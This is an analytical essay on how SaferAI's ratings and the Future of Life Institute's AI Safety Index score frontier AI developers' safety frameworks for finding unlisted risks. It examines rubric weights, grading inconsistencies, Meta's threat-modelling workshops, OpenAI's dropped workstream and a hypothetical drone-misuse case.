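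The change of leader is hard to interpret. Between the July table and the study, OpenAI's score for known risks rose from 30% to 63%, while Meta's score for risk modelling fell from 69% to 41%. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the study, so OpenAI seems to have overtaken Meta without either company changing its framework. SaferAI may have changed the rubric, or its graders may have read the same sentences differently the second time.

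## How developers scored on SaferAI's unknown-risk criterion

In the study of twelve frameworks, Amazon received the highest score on criterion 1.2, 10%, for its two sentences on red teaming. G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, and the other nine developers scored 0%. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which the Future of Life Institute printed for five companies, OpenAI scored 3%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%.

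Those five companies appear in both sets of scores, though two of them replaced their frameworks in between.

| Developer | Framework graded in the study | July 2025 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | 3% | 0% |
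| xAI | Risk management framework, August 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The July scores for Google DeepMind and xAI must be based on earlier versions, since SaferAI released that round before either company published its new version.

Stelling and colleagues call these companies the "frontier five" because they lead in model capabilities. All five score zero for unknown risks in the study, while three of the seven other developers score above zero. This difference could be chance. If the three non-zero scores had fallen at random among the twelve developers, the probability of all three landing outside the frontier five would be about one in six. The scores are also very low. A developer gets 10% for a passing mention, so Amazon's and Anthropic's scores may differ only because one company's drafters happened to include a phrase.

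SaferAI's first round of ratings, in October 2024, doesn't help much with the comparison. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI graded companies on red teaming, threat modelling and risk mitigation. Red teaming meant technical efforts to find flaws and vulnerabilities, which could include tests for named dangers as well as open-ended searches, so a company could do well on that measure without looking for unlisted risks.

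### G42 and NVIDIA

SaferAI gave both companies 10% for an internal search and 0% for a third-party one. The internal part counts for 70% of the criterion, so each company scores 7%, which adds about a third of a point to its total out of 100.

NVIDIA received its score for writing that it "may" test for "emerging risks". The phrase is as ambiguous as Amazon's "emerging critical capabilities", since it could refer to familiar risks that are growing. A score of 10% seems about right, because NVIDIA shows awareness of the idea but doesn't commit to anything.

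NVIDIA also interviews its engineering teams to pick up early warning signs of risks, which might have been a better reason to give it credit. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may well have seen it do something that no test covers, and an interviewer could learn about it before release. Stelling and colleagues credit these interviews under two governance criteria instead, challenging management (where NVIDIA scores 50%) and risk culture (75%). Similarly, xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, and this counts towards its 50% for risk culture.

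The first check under criterion 1.2 requires only a dedicated process for identifying unknown risks before release. Regular interviews for that purpose could arguably meet it, even though they aren't red teaming, since the interviewer doesn't probe the model. NVIDIA would have to say that it holds them before each release and uses them to find dangers missing from its list.

SaferAI gave G42 its mark for indicating that red teaming may reveal new risks. One line in G42's framework that fits this description is "Red teaming activity to identify and mitigate potential risks in the system". It appears among the safeguards for G42's third deployment level, which covers models approaching significant capability thresholds. A model below that level could therefore reach customers without this red teaming, even if it had a new ability that the thresholds don't measure. The passage is also mainly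 about checking that safeguards work in every setting where G42 plans to deploy the model, rather than looking for new dangers.

SaferAI gave G42 no credit for its use of outside experts under the third-party part of criterion 1.2. In the security section of G42's framework, outsiders help the company's security teams look for weaknesses that would let someone steal a model. G42 also says it will ask outsiders for advice on its capability and safeguard assessments "as deemed appropriate". Both activities concern known problems. SaferAI helped write the framework, so it is a little surprising that it contains no clearer commitment to a search that SaferAI rewards in its own rubric.

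A danger can also appear in a framework's text without being a risk domain, as fraud does in G42's. The company's thresholds cover biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Once a model crosses one of them, G42 must apply safeguards that stop determined users from producing several kinds of harmful material, including material for fraud. The model that befriends pensioners in the earlier example crossed neither threshold, so those safeguards would not have applied.

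### Text that came close and earned nothing

SaferAI's graders found no Anthropic procedure for identifying new risk domains or risk models before release. They entered "No relevant quotes found" for both internal and third-party searches. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes close to including such a procedure. Before Anthropic could conclude that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, it had to map the most likely and consequential ways the model could cause harm and make "a compelling case" that it had left out no threat model representing a substantial amount of risk.

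Anthropic could hardly make that case without looking for new routes to harm within its known domains. SaferAI reasonably counted the passage towards Anthropic's 25% score for using and publishing risk models, since a company could produce the map from research papers and expert interviews without letting anyone explore the model. Still, the passage shows at least as much awareness of unlisted risks as Amazon's two sentences, and a lenient grader could have given Anthropic 10% for its internal search.

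Anthropic also kept a list of capabilities that needed more investigation before it could decide on stronger safeguards. Cyber operations was the only capability listed. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was consulting experts about highly persuasive models but did not yet understand that capability well enough to make commitments about it. A danger can be added to the framework this way, but only if somebody has already identified it.

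Cohere mentions "multi-disciplinary red teaming" and consultations with domain experts while it trains and tests a model. SaferAI quoted both phrases under the third-party part of criterion 1.2 but gave Cohere 0%, because Cohere doesn't say that the purpose is to find new risks. Amazon doesn't clearly say so either, but it differs from Cohere in its remark about early insights.

Cohere's doubts about immature research are also why it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". On biological risk, for example, it says that existing studies often cover access to information but not the other steps an attacker would need. They also don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

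That may justify holding off on a threshold, but a search is one way to get the missing evidence. Cohere's release rule makes the problem worse. The company considers a new model acceptable if its tests show no significant regression from the previous version, but a new danger may not cause a regression on any existing test. The model in the fraud example could have matched its predecessor on everything Cohere measured and still been far better at winning people's trust.

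Frequent testing also won't reveal a danger that none of the tests measures. Anthropic scores 100% for how often it commits to repeating its evaluations and Naver scores 90%, but both score 0% for unknown risks. Microsoft, which also scores 0% for unknown risks, promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for later improvements. This may reveal that a model has become better at something Microsoft already tests.

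Meta scored 0%, even though Stelling and colleagues praise its "best-in-class awareness" that AI may introduce harms nobody can anticipate. The likely reason is timing, as SaferAI credits Meta's workshops on new threats under its criterion for monitoring after release. Meta's published risk models start with a catastrophic outcome that Meta has already named and work backwards to the capabilities that could produce it. This can uncover a new route to a known outcome, such as the compromise of a company's network, but it is much less likely to reveal an outcome that Meta hasn't considered.

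Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the best coverage of known risks in the study, at 75% each, but both score 0% for unknown risks. Somebody at Google DeepMind must have noticed that harmful manipulation was missing from the company's list, but the company's framework contains no commitment to a process for finding other omissions. Version 2.0 of the framework, which SaferAI was probably grading in July, still had the firmer promise to update safety cases through red teaming, but that promise received no credit under criterion 1.2.

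xAI's score on criterion 1.2 was already 0%, so it did not fall when xAI dropped its commitment to let outside red teams test its safeguards. Those teams would have tested protections against dangers that xAI had named.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updates among the features that these policies share. Many developers might say that these updates let them add a danger whenever they learn of one. Updates are useful, especially when outside researchers have already described a danger, but they don't require anyone to explore the company's own new model, and before release its staff may be the only people who can.

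### OpenAI's dropped workstream

OpenAI once promised something much closer to what SaferAI wants. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a "Beta" published in 2023, it described its tracked risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk". Stelling and colleagues quote both passages as evidence that the industry's gap on unknown risks "has not always existed".

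The version that replaced it, published in April 2025, omits the workstream and the Beta's emphasis on "unknown unknowns" (dangers nobody yet knows to look for). OpenAI instead relies on its criteria for adding a danger to the list. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI adds a danger that didn't exist before), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

These criteria help OpenAI judge a danger once somebody has proposed it, but the workstream's job was to find dangers to propose. OpenAI could have kept the workstream to look for new dangers and used the criteria to decide which ones deserved thresholds and regular tests.

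OpenAI's criteria could also exclude some dangers that a search would find. Fraud against pensioners, for instance, might build up slowly over thousands of conversations, and banks could recover some of the money. OpenAI could argue that this harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. It is hard to predict whether it would, because Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI doesn't explain how the categories it leaves out fail its criteria.

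The newer framework's detailed list of loss-of-control problems doesn't replace the workstream, since somebody has already named every danger on it.

SaferAI says OpenAI would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept the process from the Beta. It doesn't say how much higher, but the rubric allows a rough estimate. The word "dedicated" fits the first check well, but the quoted passages don't specify that the search happens before release or describe the team's resources or expertise. A grader could reasonably have given the internal part 25% or 50% and the third-party part 0%.

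| Possible score for the internal search | Criterion 1.2 | Points added to risk identification | Points added to OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.5% | 3.5 | About 0.9 |
| 50% | 35% | 7 | About 1.8 |

The lower estimate would put OpenAI roughly level with Anthropic at the top of the overall ranking, and the higher one would put it first. Under either estimate, OpenAI would also have the best score of the twelve developers on criterion 1.2, for a commitment it had already made once.

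OpenAI may still be looking for new categories of risk even though it dropped its commitment to do so. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that changes to a published framework may not reflect changes inside the company. But without the commitment in the Beta, outsiders have less basis for asking specific questions, such as who ran the workstream and what it found.

SaferAI rated OpenAI's risk management "weak" overall in its October 2024 round, when the Beta was still OpenAI's framework and the promise was in force. That rating covered much more than unknown risks, so it gives little indication of how the workstream itself would score now.

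### Why OpenAI fell from 3% to 0%

The missing workstream doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's later fall from 3% to 0%. Semafor reported that the July 2025 round assessed frameworks published that year, so SaferAI was almost certainly already scoring the April version by then. OpenAI therefore seems to have received two different scores for the same text, as with known risks.

The July table gives OpenAI credit for two of the five items. It scored 10% for the expertise of its internal team and 10% for the resources, time and access it offered outsiders. It got 0% for its internal methodology, for outsiders' expertise and for non-interference with their findings. The weights turn this into 3%:

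- **Internal search:** 0.30 × 10% = 3%
- **Third-party search:** 0.33 × 10% = 3.3%
- **Criterion 1.2:** (0.70 × 3%) + (0.30 × 3.3%) = about 3.1%

Graders now give each part a single mark, and the lowest scores they can give are 0% and 10%. OpenAI had scored about 3% on each of the two parts, and the closest score now allowed is 0%. Merging the items could therefore have erased OpenAI's credit even if the graders' opinion of its framework had not changed.

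The new first check, for a dedicated process, could also have lowered OpenAI's score, since skilled staff or generous access for outsiders doesn't count for much if the developer never commits to a search. The July table gives only scores, not the sentences that earned OpenAI its two marks. The graders may also have changed their judgement, but a rubric that rounds small scores down is enough to explain the fall.

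### Eight zeros or nine

Stelling and colleagues report the twelve developers' scores inconsistently. They write in their discussion that eight scored 0% and the rest 10%, but their detailed table shows nine at 0%, two at 7% and one at 10%.

The discussion may refer only to the part of the criterion that covers internal searches, where G42 and NVIDIA scored 10%. That would explain their overall scores of 7%, but it still leaves only three developers above zero, when there should be four.

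The detailed table is more likely to be right. It matches the full written entries for Amazon, Anthropic and Cohere, as well as the totals for risk identification. For example, G42's total of 17% fits a score of 7% on criterion 1.2, while a score of 10% would have produced 18%. OpenAI's total of 32% is possible only if it scored 0% for unknown risks.

The count in the discussion probably comes from an earlier draft in which a fourth developer had some credit. OpenAI is an obvious candidate, given its earlier score of 3%, but nothing in the study confirms this. Other numbers in the study also seem to come from different drafts. The main results give governance scores of 38% for G42 and 35% for OpenAI, while the detailed table gives 42% and 39%. The error in the count doesn't change the ranking, and no developer scores above 10% on either count.

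### A peer ceiling of 10%

The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get by matching the best score any developer achieved on each criterion. It is 47% for risk identification as a whole, and the unknown-risk criterion contributes very little of that.

| Part of risk identification | Weight | Best score | Points in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 63% | 25.2 |
| Unknown risks | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
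| Risk modelling | 40% | 49% | 19.6 |

If one developer had scored 50% for unknown risks, the ceiling would be about 55%. Only nine of the 65 criteria have a ceiling of 10% or less. Two of them are the internal and third-party parts of criterion 1.2. A third is the criterion on using red-team findings to update risk models, where only NVIDIA scored above zero, with 10%. The others include precise numerical limits on acceptable risk, where the lack of established methods is a more convincing excuse for low scores.

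Stelling and colleagues reason that developers could score much higher by copying their peers' best commitments, which are feasible because those peers have already made them. This is the study's main argument for optimism, but it is weaker for unknown risks because there is almost nothing to copy.

The study distinguishes between problems of adoption, where good practices exist but companies don't use them, and problems of innovation, where the practices may not exist yet. A top score of 10% suggests a problem of innovation, but other evidence suggests one of adoption. Anthropic's researchers published a method for open-ended red teaming in 2022, and in 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques that AI companies could borrow from other safety-critical industries. OpenAI had a public commitment that same year. These examples show that a developer could promise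 to look for unlisted dangers, name a team and describe how it would work, which would be enough to beat every score in the study. They don't prove that any of the methods can reliably find such dangers.

### What has changed in newer frameworks

Google DeepMind and xAI both rewrote their frameworks in 2025. They put real work into describing dangers they already knew about, but neither added a commitment that earned credit for finding others. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list, and its score for coverage of known risks rose from 25% in July to 75% in the study. xAI's score for using and publishing risk models rose from 0% to 50%. Some of these gains may come from changes in SaferAI's grading, since OpenAI's score for known risks also rose without any apparent change to its text.

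Anthropic has since made a larger change in version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The study's scores are for version 2.2, so the 0% doesn't show whether version 3 includes a search for unknown risks. The 25% for risk models may not apply to version 3 either, because Anthropic may have changed or dropped the passage about overlooked threat models. The scores in SaferAI's more recent online ranking may also differ from the study's.

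## How SaferAI scores the search for new risks after release

Meta scored 0% for unknown risks before release but has the study's highest scores for finding new risks once a model is in use. A released model can become more dangerous even if its developer never changes it. Stelling and colleagues mention new attack methods and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Users also try many things that no test team thought of.

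SaferAI has two criteria for the search after release, and a third that covers what developers do with red-team findings before it.

| Criterion | What the developer should commit to | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.4.1 | A structured process, after release, for finding new risk domains or new risk models, with a reason to expect it to work | Meta, 50% |
| 3.2.4.2 | Further risk modelling whenever that process finds something | Meta, 75% |
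| 1.3.2.2 | Changes to its risk models when red teams find something | NVIDIA, 10% |

SaferAI separately scores whether developers check that their existing safeguards still work. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 75%, because it links monitoring after release to updates of its safety cases and safeguards. But a company could monitor its biology filter closely for years and learn nothing about a danger the filter doesn't cover.

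The two criteria for the period after release are probably worth more than the 0.6 points available under criterion 1.3.2.2. They belong to risk treatment, which supplies 25 of the 100 points in a developer's total. SaferAI gives half of those, 12.5 points, to monitoring, which it splits into four parts covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the sharing of test results, and novel risks. If the four parts counted equally, the two novel-risk criteria would be worth about 3.1 points together, or 1.6 each, and Meta's scores of 50% and 75% on them would provide about 2 of its 21 points. These estimates are rough because SaferAI often gives the parts of a score unequal weights.

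### Meta's workshops

Both of Meta's scores come mainly from a short passage on threat modelling, Meta's term for risk modelling. Meta (2025) commits to "periodic threat modelling exercises". The company holds workshops with experts, including outsiders "where relevant", to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new threat scenarios that could lead to one. If the experts identify any, Meta designs new tests for them.

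SaferAI gave this process 50% under criterion 3.2.4.1. It deducted marks because Meta doesn't say how often "periodic" means, says the format may vary, and gives no justification for the design. The missing justification seems the most serious problem, since experts in a workshop can only raise dangers that occur to them. Meta could have described what earlier workshops found, or explained how it gives participants evidence from real use of its models.

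SaferAI gave the 75% under criterion 3.2.4.2 because Meta says future outcomes might be in "entirely novel risk domains" (SaferAI quotes it as "entirely new") and commits to designing tests for whatever the workshops find. SaferAI mainly objects to the trigger. Meta must hold an exercise if it finds that a model "can enable the end-to-end execution of a threat scenario", meaning the model can take an attack from the first step to the last. A model that could do nine steps out of ten would not trigger an exercise, even though it might greatly help someone who could do the tenth.

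That objection is fair, but Stelling and colleagues overstate it when they write that Meta's process triggers "only" in this case, because the periodic workshops need no trigger. In another respect, the 75% looks generous, because Meta writes that it "may need to add new outcomes" and SaferAI normally marks developers down for "may".

### The other eleven developers

On each of the two criteria, nine of the twelve developers score 10% or below, so two besides Meta must score at least 25%, the next step on SaferAI's scale. Stelling and colleagues also write that no developer apart from Meta commits to scanning for novel risks after release or to feeding discoveries back into its risk models. A score of 25% would fit a framework that mentions these steps without committing to them.

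xAI scores 10% on criterion 3.2.4.1. It mentions observing how people use its deployed models, which is a promising source of evidence, since real users may reveal a danger that a workshop would miss. But xAI appears to limit this to "risks such as the kind contemplated herein", that is, the kinds already in its framework. An employee who followed that wording could read a fraudster's conversations with pensioners and have no reason to report them.

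Meta scores 0% on criterion 1.3.2.2, as does every other developer except NVIDIA. This is odd given that Meta scores 75% for the equivalent duty after release. Meta commits to red teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model is capable enough, but it doesn't say that the findings will change its threat scenarios. They could still do so indirectly. Meta's evaluations can include red teaming, and if they show that a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, it must hold a new threat-modelling exercise. A lenient grader could have given 10% for that.

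### An imagined discovery under Meta's 2025 framework

Suppose Meta releases a model, and three months later a hobbyist posts a video in which it steers a dozen cheap drones through a derelict factory without human help. Meta's 2025 framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so an attack with drones would be a new risk domain. (The earlier example of fraud against pensioners wouldn't work here, because Meta already lists large-scale fraud and scams among its cyber outcomes.)

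Somebody at Meta first has to see the video and realise that it matters. Meta says that it needs to observe models in use and will update its framework based on what it observes, but it doesn't connect those observations to the workshops. It names its own experts, governments, outside experts and the wider AI community as sources for its threat modelling, but not users or incident reports. Any of the listed sources could pass the video to the right team, but the process doesn't ensure that this happens.

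The trigger won't start an exercise for the drones, because it depends on a threat scenario that Meta has already written, and Meta has none for drones. This is a bigger weakness than the high bar that SaferAI criticises. Even when the trigger works, the exercise is meant only to find out whether other barriers remain between the model and a catastrophe that Meta has already named. Meta also promises an exercise in advance when it expects a model to go well beyond the current frontier, but that would apply to a later model. Meta would not consider the drones until its next periodic workshop, and it sets no date for that.

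If the experts at that workshop take the danger seriously, they have to check it against Meta's four criteria for including an outcome, which closely resemble OpenAI's. The "net new" criterion would probably cause the most argument. Meta's version requires that the harm not already be possible at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. Armed groups already fly drones, so the experts would have to decide whether a model makes attacks enough cheaper or larger to count as a new danger. Meta lists the criteria but doesn't say who settles such a disagreement.

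If the danger qualifies, Meta designs a test for it. But Meta doesn't promise in the workshop passage to run that test on the model it has already released. The main measures in its table of risk thresholds are stopping development and withholding a release, which are of little use three months after launch. Meta also said in 2025 that it intended to keep releasing models openly, and a company can't recall model weights that people have downloaded. In practice, the test would mostly help protect the public from risks in the next model.

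The last step is to change the framework. Meta specifically promises to do this only if a model reaches the critical threshold and an exercise finds that barriers to catastrophe remain. It will then add the new threat scenarios and repeat its assessments. That procedure starts from a listed outcome, so it wouldn't cover drones. For a new domain, Meta says only that it "may need to" add outcomes and makes a general promise to update the framework, so it could hold the workshop, build the test and still leave drones out of the published document.

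### Why the same workshops earned nothing before release

Meta's 0% on criterion 1.2 is probably due to the timing of its workshops, which Meta doesn't present as monitoring after release. It describes them under the heading "Anticipate", in the first of three stages that end with a decision on whether to release the model. The exercise for models beyond the current frontier is even less like monitoring, because Meta would hold it while planning the model, to work out whether the model "may pose novel risks".

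This makes the 0% hard to defend under the wording of SaferAI's first check, which is for a dedicated process before release. Stelling and colleagues write that no developer "describes an explicit intent for discovering previously unidentified risk categories or vectors". Yet Meta says its workshops are meant "to identify new catastrophic outcomes and/or threat scenarios".

The best argument for SaferAI's score is that the criterion's title includes "open-ended red teaming", and experts can hold a workshop without testing the model. They might discuss hypothetical dangers for a day and miss one that a tester would find in an hour. SaferAI may also have wanted to avoid crediting the same passage twice, although it does consider Amazon's two sentences on red teaming under two criteria.

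A grader who accepted the workshops as a partial answer might have given Meta 25% for its internal search. A much higher score would be hard to justify, because Meta doesn't describe the time, resources or access that participants get. As with OpenAI's dropped workstream, 25% would have been enough for the best score of the twelve developers on criterion 1.2. Meta would still have stayed fourth overall, behind G42.

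### What Meta changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework that SaferAI had scored. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps nearly all the wording on which SaferAI based the two high scores and strengthens some of the text around it.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | Periodic, in a format that may vary | The same, still with no stated interval |
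| New domains | Future outcomes might be in "entirely novel risk domains" | The same |
| Trigger for an extra exercise | A model can enable a threat scenario from end to end | A model is likely to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Exercises in advance | For models that Meta expects to go well beyond the frontier | For models with new capabilities |
| Sources for threat modelling | Experts, governments and the wider AI community | Also literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses |
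| Adding a new risk | Meta "may need to" add outcomes | Meta keeps that sentence but also says it "will" include risks that its exercises identify and that meet the four criteria |

The lower trigger addresses much of SaferAI's objection under criterion 3.2.4.2, so Meta could reasonably expect more than 75% if SaferAI applied the same rubric to the new text. The 50% under criterion 3.2.4.1 would be harder to raise because, although Meta now promises to update the framework at least every twelve months, it still doesn't say how often it holds the workshops or why they should work.

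The new version closes two of the gaps in the imagined drone case. User feedback and incidents now feed into threat modelling, and there is a firm process for adding a danger that meets the criteria to the framework. But the trigger still depends on an existing threat scenario. Meta also says only that it "may choose to" re-evaluate certain models after revising the framework, so it might never run the new test on the model in the hobbyist's video.

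Meta has begun to consider drones. The 2026 version adds loss of control as a full risk domain and discusses "physical autonomy" as an emerging one, with an example in which swarms of commercial drones injure people or destroy infrastructure. It also describes a possible first test, in which a model must fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a simple simulation. If the model failed, Meta might conclude that it couldn't do such things in the real world.

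It is unclear whether the workshops led Meta to add physical autonomy. Meta promises to record a justification for each update in its change log, but the April 2026 entry lists the changes without reasons. SaferAI found no evidence that the process works, and a sentence tracing the addition to a particular workshop or incident would have been good evidence.

Physical autonomy also has no binding threshold yet, because Meta considers the available tests too immature. The framework would therefore not require Meta to delay releasing a model that could direct a swarm of drones, even though Meta has named and described that danger.

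## How the AI Safety Index gathers evidence and grades developers

The AI Safety Index covers both what developers have done and what they promise in their frameworks. Its reviewers give letter grades for six broad domains, so no developer receives a separate grade for its search for unlisted risks.

### A file on each company

An indicator is one item of evidence in the Index, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its models. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators.

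| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | The tests a company ran on its current flagship model, and whether outsiders took part |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, real incidents and military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework, judged as a piece of risk management |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
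| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation |

The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 indicators from the Winter 2025 edition and added two on current harms. It chose the nine companies based partly on a public leaderboard of AI models as of 11 April 2026 and partly on their continued investment in new systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model near the top of the leaderboard at the time.

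Staff at the Institute then compile a file on each company. They prefer the company's own documents but also use investigative journalism for undisclosed practices. To fill gaps, they emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but xAI didn't, for the first time since the first edition. Answering the survey is also an indicator under Information Sharing, so a company that ignores it may lose credit both for not answering and for the missing information.

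Sixteen of the survey questions concern whistleblowing, and six concern outside testing before release. The rest cover the company's internal use of models and its safety practices, frameworks and teams. No part of the survey is devoted to unlisted risks. The questions on outside testing come closest, and the Institute expanded them for this edition to ask whether testers have financial, governance or commercial ties to the company.

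The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the files to its reviewers the same day. It published the grades in July, but they don't reflect anything a company did or disclosed after the cutoff. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that their official accounts are truthful.

### What reviewers have to consider

Seven experts, whom the Future of Life Institute describes as volunteers, graded companies for the Summer 2026 edition. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. They give every company one letter grade per domain and can add a short justification.

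The grading sheets include a scale for each domain. For Risk Assessment, an A requires "Comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" with strong validity, reproducibility and independent review. A company with partial assessments and little outside input gets a C, and one with no credible assessment gets an F. The scale doesn't mention looking for dangers beyond the usual list. A reviewer could reasonably read "comprehensive" as including that search, or as meaning only thorough testing for expected dangers.

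The Future of Life Institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer may treat one as decisive and another as irrelevant. Reviewers can explain their weighting on the grading form, but they don't have to. So no reviewer has to give any weight to a search for unlisted risks, and readers usually can't tell whether anyone did.

The sheets do include extracts from the EU's Code of Practice and from American state laws beside the evidence on each company. One extract from the Code gives reviewers a relevant standard, under which developers should include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is close to what SaferAI wants, though unexpected behaviours can also appear in a domain the company already tests.

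The Institute offers these extracts as context, not as a rubric. A reviewer following the instructions could therefore adopt the Code as a standard and mark down every company that lacks open-ended testing, or could ignore the extract.

### From letters to a score

The Index uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

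If three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a B- (2.7) and a C+ (2.3) in one domain, the average is 2.67. The nearest letter is a B-, but the Institute appears to round down, based on its published results, so the company would get a C+. Anthropic, for example, has an overall score of 2.66 and an overall grade of C+.

Rounding down can make a small change look large. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, and its grade in the results table fell from a C+ to a C. (The grade is still given as a C+ in one sentence of the Summer 2026 report.) Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-. Scoring one grade step higher in any one domain would have raised its overall score by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 and made it the only company above a C+.

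The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. An average of 2.7 could mean that every reviewer gave a B-, or that half gave an A- and half a C-. Readers therefore can't tell from the published grade whether reviewers disagreed, for example, about how much unlisted risks matter.

### Unlisted risks in the Safety Frameworks domain

The index refers to unlisted risks most clearly in its Safety Frameworks domain. The domain's four indicators follow SaferAI's rubric and cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

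The percentages for five developers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table almost certainly come from SaferAI, although the table doesn't name it as the source. This is an inference from the table's line on unknown risks, which has the same title, number and weight as criterion 1.2 in SaferAI's later study. The Institute also credits SaferAI with the structure of this domain.

"Risk Identification" was again one of the four indicators in Winter 2025. None of the 35 indicators the Future of Life Institute listed for that edition was specifically about unlisted risks. The same is true of the 37 in Summer 2026, although the risk identification indicator includes the subject. Its definition covers how thoroughly a company has addressed known risks and whether it has "engaged in open-ended red teaming to uncover potential novel threats". The Institute explains that a company can only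 reduce the risks it has identified, and that companies using several methods are more likely to catch new threats before release.

The sheet then divides the indicator into three rows, numbered as in SaferAI's rubric: known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling. The unknown risks row has a short description of each company's text instead of a percentage.

| Developer | Evidence in the row on unknown risks | Safety Frameworks grade |
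|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No measures before release to identify new risk domains. Anthropic relies on literature reviews, expert consultation, its own research, monitoring and incident investigations. | B- |
| OpenAI | Adversarial testing, red teaming and bug bounties to find unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats in its corporate, research and product systems | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains | C |
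| Meta | Threat-modelling exercises to help determine whether models with new capabilities may pose novel risks | C- |
| xAI | No process specifically for unknown risks, but an emphasis on realistic test environments | D |
| Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | Not applicable, because neither has a framework | D- |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | Not applicable, because neither has a framework | F |

The Index's sheet for Anthropic covers version 3.2 of the company's rewritten scaling policy, from April 2026, and the separate compliance framework that SaferAI chose not to grade. The Institute found no measures in either document for identifying new risk domains before release. This finding helps to settle whether the rewritten policy includes a search for unknown risks, which SaferAI's study left open. Anthropic's literature reviews and expert consultations could still turn up an unlisted risk, but neither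 requires anyone to explore the new model.

OpenAI's entry looks stronger than it probably is. It refers to "unknown vulnerabilities", a phrase the Institute found on the same pages of OpenAI's framework that it cites for security audits. OpenAI seems to be describing how it looks for ways to break into its own systems, not for new harms its models could cause. An undiscovered flaw in a login page, for example, is not an unlisted risk. SaferAI's study gave the same document 0% for unknown risks. A reviewer working quickly through nine companies might miss the difference and give OpenAI credit here.

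Google DeepMind's commitment comes from version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 2026, which is newer than the version in SaferAI's study. The company has committed to continue the assessment, which is stronger than saying it "may", but the sheet lists no team, method or date. Under SaferAI's three checks, the commitment would still have little evidence of resources or expertise behind it.

The Institute also lists Meta's threat modelling as evidence on unknown risks, while SaferAI credited the earlier version of that process only after release. The Index's sheet seems closer to Meta's text on this point.

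These choices about what goes in the row have no fixed effect on the grades. An Index reviewer reads it along with the rows on thresholds, safeguards, audits, board oversight and other subjects, then gives one letter grade for all of them together.

### Unlisted risks in tests that companies have run

Risk Assessment covers what companies have done, so a developer could get credit for searching for unlisted risks even if its framework doesn't promise to. The six indicators cover tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of a company's tests, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, but none measures that search separately.

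The first of these has the most evidence, which the Future of Life Institute sorts into five groups of dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. Other dangers have no row. If Meta had tested whether its flagship model, Muse Spark, could land a drone on furniture, the Institute's staff would have had to put the result elsewhere or leave it out.

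The fixed rows do show where a company's testing went beyond what one of its policies requires. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, although its compliance framework does. For Claude Opus 4.7, its flagship model in this edition, Anthropic tested two kinds of influence campaign, one to suppress voting and one to polarise a country's politics. It concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most of the work.

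Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could change the beliefs of human participants. The model did better than a non-AI comparison, with an odds ratio of up to 3.6, but stayed below the company's alert threshold. Of the tests in the sheets, this one comes closest to measuring the skill in the earlier fraud example, in which a model wins pensioners' trust.

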